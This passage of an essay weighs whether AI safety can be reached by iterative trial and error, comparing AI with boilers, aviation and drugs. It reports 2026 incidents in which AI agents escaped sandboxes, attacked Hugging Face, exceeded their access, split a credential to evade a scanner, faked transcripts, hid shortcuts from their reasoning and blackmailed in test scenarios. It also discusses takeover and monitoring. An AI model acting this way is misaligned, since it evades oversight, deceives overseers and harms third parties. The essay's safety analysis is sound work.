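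Yudkowsky expects such defences to fail. In *AGI Ruin* he predicts that superintelligences would make agreements with each other and leave humans out. In *Irretrievability* he adds that balancing AIs against each other would still be a single attempt, because everyone dies if the arrangement fails. He is right about that, but it does not establish how likely the arrangement is to fail. Carlsmith thinks research on preventing AIs from coordinating is neglected, and that preventing coordination could be an important defence while AIs are only somewhat superhuman. He too thinks it would be difficult with much more capable AIs.

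### A critical try can be likely to succeed

A mistake can be irreversible without being likely. Carlsmith gives the example of drinking from a new bottle of water. If it contains a deadly poison, the drinker can't learn from the mistake, but hardly anyone worries about this because it is so unlikely. People have also got difficult things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, after practising in situations that were similar enough and less dangerous. So the argument needs its fourth step, because very high stakes on the first critical try are no particular reason to expect failure.

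Readers of *Irretrievability* discussed which other dangers involve critical tries. One asked whether every extinction threat allows only one try, since extinction is irreversible. Another replied that a try is critical if making it is likely to prevent further tries. An asteroid heading for Earth usually presents a deadline rather than a critical try, because people might have time to launch a second mission if the first one missed. Building a shield close to Earth would be a critical try, since nobody could see whether it worked until the asteroid arrived.

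In the most useful of the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, pointed out that being "first" is a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit was a real first attempt, but an eleventh flight with different astronauts hardly is one if ten identical capsules have already carried astronauts safely to a space station. Downer makes the same distinction with the idea of design stability. Kokotajlo concluded that people could make a dangerous attempt less of a first by testing in very realistic conditions, or make it less critical by adding monitoring and backups.

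He also expects more than one critical try, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. He puts the chance of failing a single try at roughly one in three for people with the usual optimism about their own projects. At that rate, if the tries are independent, the chance of passing two is 44% and the chance of passing three is 30%. He thinks that secrecy, poor understanding of how AI works and, above all, competition between companies make the real odds much worse. He gives an 80% or 90% chance of failure if the companies race as they now plan to. His overall estimate of disaster is lower, because governments might agree on good rules first.

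His group has run war games in which participants play companies, governments and AIs. In several of them, the AIs warned their chief executives that they could not reliably align the next generation and needed more time. The chief executives overruled them because a rival might get ahead. A game is weak evidence of what real executives would do, but the missing condition in these games was someone with the motive and authority to act, which was also the weakest condition for steam boilers.

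### How much weaker systems can teach

Yudkowsky gives several reasons in *AGI Ruin* why an AI that behaves well when weak might not do so when it is powerful:

- Training works by correcting mistakes, and nobody can correct a mistake that has killed everyone. Good behaviour must carry over from safe training to dangerous use.
- A more capable AI has options that a weaker one never had to consider. An AI cannot seriously weigh up whether to overpower its makers until it could succeed.
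- Some faults appear late. One is deliberately looking safer than it is, and Yudkowsky guesses that this fault is about average in when it appears. If so, about half of all the faults will first appear after AIs have begun to deceive people.
- Several safeguards may fail together if capabilities grow quickly. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, and for tens of thousands of years they mostly did what it had selected for. Then they invented contraception, along with many other technologies, in a very short time.

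Researchers could try to produce faults in weak systems, where they are harmless, before the same faults would appear in a powerful one. Yudkowsky thinks this might help, but only if researchers foresee all the important faults, reproduce them in the right form, and find remedies that still work in the powerful system.

Kokotajlo adds that a capable AI might recognise a test and behave differently when it is really in charge of something. None of the historical technologies had this difficulty. Engineers can put a dummy of the right weight in the astronaut's seat and learn how a rocket will fly, because it will fly the same way with an astronaut aboard.

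*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) is the best-known reply. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but denies that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot by trial and error, partly because they can already study small models of alignment failures.

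Christiano's paraphrase was a little unfair. Yudkowsky had written in *AGI Ruin* that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, although he gives that information little value in most of what follows. Their real disagreement is about whether people can learn enough. Suppose a powerful AI would have ten faults, any of which would be fatal, and work on weaker systems has a 90% chance of removing each one, independently of the others. Researchers would have learned a great deal, but their chance of removing all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the chance of removing each fault were 99%, the chance of removing all ten would be about 90%. If there were only three faults, and a 90% chance of removing each, the chance of removing them all would be about 73%.

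In 2026 several commenters on *Irretrievability* reached a similar view of the dispute. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed that there will be critical tries. He thinks the chance of disaster depends heavily on preparation with weaker AIs, including research on their faults, better defences for the rest of the world, and useful work that the AIs do themselves. How much this helps will depend on how long people have, how well they use the time and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones. Marks thinks that Yudkowsky rarely addresses the best reasons for expecting such preparation to work. Another commenter noted that the essay contains no argument that could settle how much of what people learn from weaker AIs will apply to stronger ones.

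That criticism is fair. The essay's examples show that careful people sometimes fail at a first attempt, but not how often. Most recent Mars missions have succeeded, as have just over half of new rockets on their first flights. Yudkowsky can correctly reply that engineers understand rockets far better than anyone understands AI. That is a reason to expect worse odds for AI than for rockets, but it does not establish that failure is nearly certain.

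Moving in small steps helps only if each step reveals something about the next. One commenter compared AI with the old fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Exploding bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful would not have shown that the full-sized bomb was safe. But the danger depended on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, which physicists could measure safely. AI researchers would need a similar quantity to measure in weak systems, and nobody has shown that they have found one.

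*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a more optimistic case for small steps. It argues that methods only have to carry over from each model to the next, not directly from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-5.4 (2026), and that there has been no sudden break so far, even though AI already does much of the work of AI research. Readers replied that people were still guiding most of that research, so the real test had not come. One added that developers check for hidden aims partly by showing that a model is not capable enough to conceal them, and that this evidence weakens with every generation.

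Some researchers hope that interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI, would let them see that an AI was planning a takeover and stop it, making an otherwise fatal failure recoverable. Yudkowsky accepts that interpretability might expose a dangerous AI, but points out that it would not show anyone how to build a safe one. If developers trained an AI until their interpretability tools stopped detecting bad plans, they might only teach it to make plans that the tools miss.

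Many others hope to hand the problem to AIs that are trustworthy and slightly better at research than humans. In that case, the critical try might be the decision to rely on those AIs, well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky doubts that current methods will produce AIs good enough for this. But he wrote in the comments that he would count it as a victory if such AIs could keep the world stable and recognise when they could not align their successors.

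### Does the AI also get only one attempt?

An AI that tried to take over would also be doing so for the first time, with no data on how people would respond. One reader of *Irretrievability* therefore asked why the AI's attempt wouldn't be the one to fail. Others pointed out that both sides in a war have only one attempt, and one of them often wins. Germany also had only one attempt at its plan for the Ardennes.

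A single contest also tends to favour the weaker side, since a weak chess player is more likely to win one game than a match of five. This would help people against a stronger AI if the gap was not too large, but it would hardly matter against a vastly superior one. The objection is strongest for an AI that is only slightly more capable than it needs to be, and the first AI with any real chance of success may be of this kind.

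However, a failed takeover attempt may not be the last. If nobody noticed it, or if a copy of the AI was hidden elsewhere, the AI could try again. With a 10% chance of success each time, one of the first seven attempts would probably succeed if people learned nothing between them. To stay safe, people would have to notice the early failures and use them to make later attempts much less likely to succeed.

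An attempt that people caught would be a very informative near miss, and Carlsmith counts on learning from such cases. One commenter was less hopeful, because clumsy early attempts might persuade people that the danger is manageable, especially if companies treated each attempt as a security flaw and fixed only that flaw. Future AIs could also learn from reading about these failures. And humanity could lose even if the AI did too, for instance if the AI released a deadly virus and then could not keep its own power stations running.

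### Wentworth's argument about hidden problems

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth describes several ways people could keep testing and improving AI for years without noticing the faults that matter most, so his argument does not depend on a sudden takeover.

People may hide problems from themselves. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages. The developers soon learn to remove the messages and leave the errors. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training AI, has the same effect. People rate an AI's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more common. This rewards good answers, but also bad ones that look good. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to move in front of a ball so that the hand appeared to be holding it.

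People may also fail to check for the right danger. Suppose an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage, and it works perfectly. Someone later discovers that the design is easy to turn into a bomb. The AI could have explained this, but nobody asked. Asking would not always help, because people may lack the knowledge to judge the answer. If one adviser told a medieval lord that gunpowder would explode and another told him that it let people see distant places, a lord who had never seen gunpowder could not tell which adviser was right.

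Other problems appear too slowly, as the harm from leaded petrol did, or are hard to measure. Wentworth quotes an example from an earlier essay by Christiano. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate. Helping that person decide whether the candidate would be good for society is much harder to learn this way, because no quick result shows whether the help was good.

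The main objection in the comments was that Wentworth treats iteration as either working or failing. The critic argued that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so it might improve the odds up to a point and then stop helping. Wentworth replied that such middle cases are rare. He expects iteration to fail for advanced AI with a probability close to one. If he is wrong, he thinks companies will fix the problems anyway because their customers will complain, so extra research will seldom change the outcome. The critic answered that research could still do the most good in the middle cases, even if they made up only 5% of the possibilities.

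The history of older technologies partly supports the critic. Wentworth considers middle cases rare, but steam boilers were one. Owners' self-interest was not enough to make them safe, and deliberate inspection helped a great deal. However, boilers could not hide their faults from inspectors on purpose, and there was plenty of time to improve them. Another commenter noted that a deadline limits the number of rounds in which iteration can succeed, and that the problem changes as AI becomes more capable.

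Max Harms, an alignment researcher and novelist, tried to estimate the odds in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*. He imagined an AI that works like a thousand fast and brilliant people and mostly accepts correction. Its developers are extremely careful and have no competitors. He considered three dangers:

- a sudden jump in capability, with a 25% chance of causing disaster
- deception or hidden problems, with a 50% chance
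- confusion about what the developers should be aiming for, with a 70% chance

If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Harms called this thinking aloud. He agrees with Wentworth that the project would probably fail, but disagrees that anyone can know in advance that it must. If a student keeps solving new algebra problems while the teacher watches for cheating, the teacher has some evidence that the student understands algebra, even without seeing into the student's mind.

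Wentworth answered that people who measure something indirectly are usually wrong about what they are measuring. Training can reward an AI for appearing to search its own thoughts for faults, but it cannot directly reward the search, and pretending may be easier than searching. Some fields avoid this problem because enough customers can recognise a bad product. In his view, most other fields either make no progress or only appear to make it.

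### How views had moved by late 2026

Christiano is still known for the optimistic side of this debate, but in 2023 he put the total chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and in November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. He defined a takeover as AIs pursuing their own goals while a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the American military. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a similar warning at the same event.

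Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's estimate of about 10% for the coming year and says he wants AI companies to stop working on better algorithms now. Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance that a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government would exist within a year. If both figures cover the same period and a takeover would require such a system, they imply about a 30% chance of a takeover once one exists. That is close to Kokotajlo's one in three for a single critical try.

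Christiano has not adopted Yudkowsky's view. He accepted in 2022 that there would be a first critical try, and 30% is far from near-certain failure. His view has changed most on how soon that try could come, and an earlier one leaves less time for the trial and error his reply depended on. He told Patel that better methods of grading AIs' work should help for the next few generations. But he does not think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes AIs will find the solution themselves while progress is at its fastest. Christiano had joined OpenAI's board shortly before the interview but spoke as a private citizen.

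Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects superintelligence within about two to three years. He told the podcast host Tom Reed in June 2026 that the leading companies have broadly similar plans for controlling it. Irving thinks that those plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

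## How present AI systems compare with the historical cases

The leading AI companies have gone ahead without a strong argument that their plans will work. They build a model, see what goes wrong and try to fix it in the next one, much as boiler makers and aircraft designers did. By late 2026 the companies had reported enough failures to compare AI with older technologies on the six conditions for iteration.

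### Why some people expect iteration to work

OpenAI used to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do most mental work as well as a person) would arrive in a single jump. In that case, developers would learn little from weaker systems, and could practise for AGI only by treating those systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives this as the reason the company at first withheld its language model GPT-2.

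OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In what it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a model, studies how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next. This also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". If a model became too risky to release, the company might limit access to trusted users, or release only tools that the AI had developed.

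Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. It had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, which was already a cautious form of iteration. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage also thinks OpenAI's new account favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Drug regulators instead require the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe, which kept thalidomide off the American market.

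In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect iteration to work for a different reason. They think the risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it, and that organisations adopt it slowly where mistakes are costly. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI would have to perform well in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that one that followed instructions too literally would fail early.

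They also regard cutting corners on safety to beat competitors as an old problem that regulation has solved before, including in steamboats and aviation. They think the same is happening with self-driving cars, where Cruise lost its licence after deploying its cars aggressively and the more cautious Waymo pulled ahead. Regulation has worked less well for social media, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

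The steamboat example supports Narayanan and Kapoor only partly, since regulation did not clearly work until Congress passed a second law fourteen years after the first. A bigger problem is that several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened in developers' own tests, before any customer had to decide whether to adopt the systems. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of what they say about jobs but not about safety, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that its makers did not foresee.

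Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has published the most explicit plan for iteration. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* takes its name from the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan is for AI that is roughly as capable as a human expert:

1. Train the model to be helpful and honest.
2. Audit it with many different methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
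3. If there is a warning sign, work out roughly what caused it, return to an earlier stage of training and try again.
4. When the audits find nothing more, release the model, but keep monitoring it.

According to the essay, this will probably take only a few rounds and a model that passes will very likely be safe, though each round puts some selection pressure on the audits. Developers throw away the unsafe models they catch and keep any they miss.

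Suppose the audits miss one unsafe model in a hundred and never reject a safe one. If half of all attempts produce a safe model, about 1% of the models that pass will be unsafe. If only one attempt in a hundred produces a safe model, about half of those that pass will be unsafe, even with the same audits. So when many models in a row have failed the audits, that is a reason to distrust the first one that passes.

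Anthropic thinks developers might be able to repeat the process thousands of times without spoiling the audits if they have excellent versions of all those proposed. Even a handful of rounds could be too many if they have only two or three audits. Anthropic expects the plan to start failing for AI that is much better than people at reasoning about safety, and hopes human-level AIs will have helped find better methods by then.

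### Provisional scores

These scores use the same scale as the seventeen older technologies, from 0 (hardly met) to 2 (largely met).

| Condition | Score | Reason for a high score | Reason for a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivable | 2 | Known failures have been limited | More capable systems could do much more harm |
| Visible | 1 | Models write down much of their reasoning | They can leave out what matters |
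| Numerous | 2 | Companies have found many incidents | Few of them were serious |
| Informative | 1 | Some fixes have carried over to newer models | Models change within months |
| Correctable | 1 | A company can withdraw a model it hosts | Nobody can withdraw one that people have downloaded |
| Motive and authority | 1 | Companies have paused training | Most commitments are voluntary, and rivals keep going |

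Pesticides have the same six scores as present AI systems, and their record is mixed. Drugs, which became safe, differ from AI only in being easier to recall. These comparisons are tentative, because changing one disputed score would alter them.

### Many failures, limited so far

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that could not succeed honestly began looking for ways to cheat. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reconstructs what followed in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

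OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of the others there. The agents began using the store to exchange messages. In five days about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was not part of their task.

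METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours the agents had found a way to generate the hidden codes, but they expected a second check on how they had obtained the codes. They attacked another company to get past that check, which OpenAI had never set up, as far as METR could tell.

Anthropic has reported similar failures by its Claude models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form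 on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. So AI developers have far more failures to study than reactor designers do, and new ones occur often.

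An optimist can compare these incidents to aviation's near misses, which taught engineers a great deal and did little harm. But nuclear operators had dealt with many stuck valves and were still unprepared for a tsunami. The incidents also stayed small partly because the agents were limited in what they could do. The survivability score of 2 covers only the failures so far, and those who worry about a first critical try expect a later failure to be less survivable.

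### How long detection took

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, for incidents and found three. It missed a set of transcripts from models that had also been online. Anthropic reports that staff found these in August while preparing files for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Staff then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

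Another delay came after the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable". *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

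How much a delay in finding a problem matters for iteration depends on how quickly new versions appear. Seven months is far shorter than the decades it took to establish the harm from leaded petrol, but petrol hardly changed in those decades. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7 was already in use before anyone found the problem.

The search also depended on an outsider. Anthropic found the missing transcripts because METR was going to read them, though Anthropic might have found them anyway.

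### Faults that go unmentioned

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives inspectors more useful evidence than any boiler did. When a security scanner blocked a long-running OpenAI model from using a login credential, the model split the credential into two pieces so that the scanner would not recognise it. It explained this purpose in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

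Developers can easily damage this source of evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that accidentally put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The model was also learning to take shortcuts, meaning ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

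If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. The number that the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop must therefore have come from the model writing less about each shortcut. A developer who tracked only the wording would have missed the increase in shortcuts and thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

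In a similar run without this pressure, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure caused the change. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the result to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Wentworth's software executive made the same mistake by deliberately paying developers to remove error messages.

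Transcripts can also be misleading because agents may falsify them. The agents in OpenAI's hacking test looked for ways to falsify their own records, and METR found successful faking in about 7% of the transcripts it checked, all of it on a small scale.

Models also sometimes recognise tests, which aircraft cannot do. Anthropic used test scenarios to see whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would, for example, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model often wrote that it was probably being tested. According to a statement quoted by the programmer Willison, Anthropic decided not to publish the full results because it did not trust them to show how the model would behave in a real situation.

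Anthropic's bumpers essay is more optimistic, arguing that thorough testing before release might have caught essentially every naturally occurring case of misbehaviour so far. OpenAI later found failures that its existing tests had missed, but better tests might have caught those too. The claim is hard to disprove because nobody could list a fault that no method can detect.

### Whether lessons carry over to the next model

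An old airliner's record is good evidence about a new one because airliner designs are stable. AI has little of that stability, and may have less every year. One measure of change is pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's data that this loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual formulas had implied a slowdown.

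At that rate, one year brings as much improvement as seven did before, so developers' experience goes out of date sooner. But a lower loss does not make a model more dangerous, and two models with very different losses might behave alike.

OpenAI learned this from a test of the same long-running model, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The model was working on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. It was told to post the results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's public rules, which asked for results on the website GitHub. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have kept it offline, and then posted its work. Earlier models had stopped when something blocked them.

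The sandbox therefore had a good record partly because the models had not tried very hard to get past it. Regulators misread the 737's pre-MAX safety record in much the same way.

In 2025 Anthropic found that leading models sometimes resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says it has removed the behaviour completely from newer models. Iteration is supposed to work this way, with developers finding a fault, tracing its cause and correcting it. However, the newer models may instead have learned to recognise the test.

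In later case studies, Anthropic describes new faults in which models altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person they were supposed to assist. Researchers can now measure these faults and build safeguards against them, as they did for blackmail. A less hopeful observer would point out that Concorde's engineers also fixed each tyre failure they had seen, but the fatal one was of a kind they had not seen before.

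OpenAI found that when it turned real incidents into tests and improved the model's results on them, the model also behaved better in actual use. Staff then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught many more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be minor. One missed action was a command to shut down every process that the model was allowed to stop on its machine. It was partly luck that the command did no harm, because it timed out before it ran.

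OpenAI published this account as a success for iterative deployment on 20 July 2026, the week after the attack on Hugging Face. The new safeguards were for staff using the model, but the attack came from an evaluation, so one part of the company had not yet applied what another had learned. Similarly, the staff at Chernobyl had never learned what really went wrong at the Leningrad reactor.

General explanations would carry over to new systems better than individual fixes. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler, Braun et al., 2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a bad trait more common. If it works on the largest models, developers could look for the same pressures in systems they have not built yet. Marten's list of the causes of boiler explosions was useful for a similar reason, because corrosion weakened boilers of every design.

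### Hosted models and downloaded ones

Most people use the leading AI models through the developer's own computers. The developer can change or switch off such a model for everyone at once. This is technically easier than grounding a fleet of aircraft, although businesses that depend on the model will object.

Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model, alter it and pass on copies, and the developer cannot recall those copies. Released organisms also cannot be recalled once they start to breed.

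Downloadable models are only months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated in December that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

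Some incidents stay hidden for about as long as these gaps last. Suppose a fault appears once models reach a certain level of ability, and a developer takes seven months to find it. If a downloadable model reaches that level after three months, people will have been running it for four months before anyone knows about the fault. Many faults come from one company's training methods and would not appear in another company's model, but abilities such as hacking would.

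Kapoor and Narayanan draw a different conclusion from the short gap. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that restricting AI models gains a few months at most and requires ever harsher enforcement. They would rather strengthen whatever an attacker might target, by using AI to find security holes in hospitals, schools and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that people beat computer worms without restricting computers, though they admit this was painful.

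This is Wildavsky's resilience applied to AI, and it too works only for harms that people can recover from. A few months of delay may also be worth more than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest, because defenders could use them to fix the security holes that a new model finds. They accept this for modest measures such as testing before release. They also concede in the earlier essay that open models, which they favour for spreading power and strengthening defences, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

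Even a hosted model can do things that its developer cannot undo. OpenAI quickly withdrew its model's GitHub post, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-breaking entries cite the method, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 that credits the original post. The leak was harmless and even helped the contest, but a weapon design would have been just as hard to withdraw.

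### Who acts, and for how long

AI companies have stopped work because of safety several times in 2026.

| When | Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | OpenAI | Staff use of its long-running model | Until new safeguards were ready |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Two weeks |
| Announced 1 September | Anthropic | Some training and hacking tests | Briefly, for most of it |
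| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Eleven days |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

Most of these pauses followed a failure. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models after the three incidents it disclosed in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It then built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI's September pause began when a research model gained limited access to the internet. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that no incident had prompted the November delay.

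The pauses show that someone in these companies has the authority to stop, but they were short. In the 1970s, geneticists held back their riskiest experiments for almost two years. They paused together, whereas an AI company that pauses alone may fall behind. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days. A short pause can still be worthwhile if the company uses it to fix something.

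OpenAI has also changed its rules. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) introduces safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release, similar to the phases of a drug trial. The company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These safeguards depend on OpenAI enforcing its own rules when they conflict with its commercial interests.

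Outside checks are developing more slowly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 do not contradict that judgment, since none was close to a catastrophe. METR reviewed the report independently.

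METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack went further, because its staff and a colleague from another research group worked inside OpenAI for six days. But OpenAI decided which dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the report notes every important removal. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

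Air accident investigators do not need the manufacturer's permission to investigate. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. That would bring AI closer to aviation practice, but it would still depend on the companies' consent unless governments required it.

In the United States, the next step is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Steamboat inspections achieved little until the 1852 law gave inspectors a clear test and the power to order changes. The AI auditors may soon have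 standards, but the accord does not give them the power to order changes.

Courts may supply some of the missing pressure on AI companies to improve safety. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that better safeguards would have prevented it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this to help, because they think companies stop skimping on safety once they have to pay for the harm they cause. Victorian boiler owners rarely had to pay for such harm, and most declined inspection.

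But lawsuits take years, and AI companies compete month by month. Anthropic's bumpers plan assumes that competition and regulation will leave developers enough time to make an early AGI demonstrably safe. Yet the essay describing the plan says the company chose trial and error over a deeper understanding of alignment partly because it could not count on having that time in such a competitive industry.
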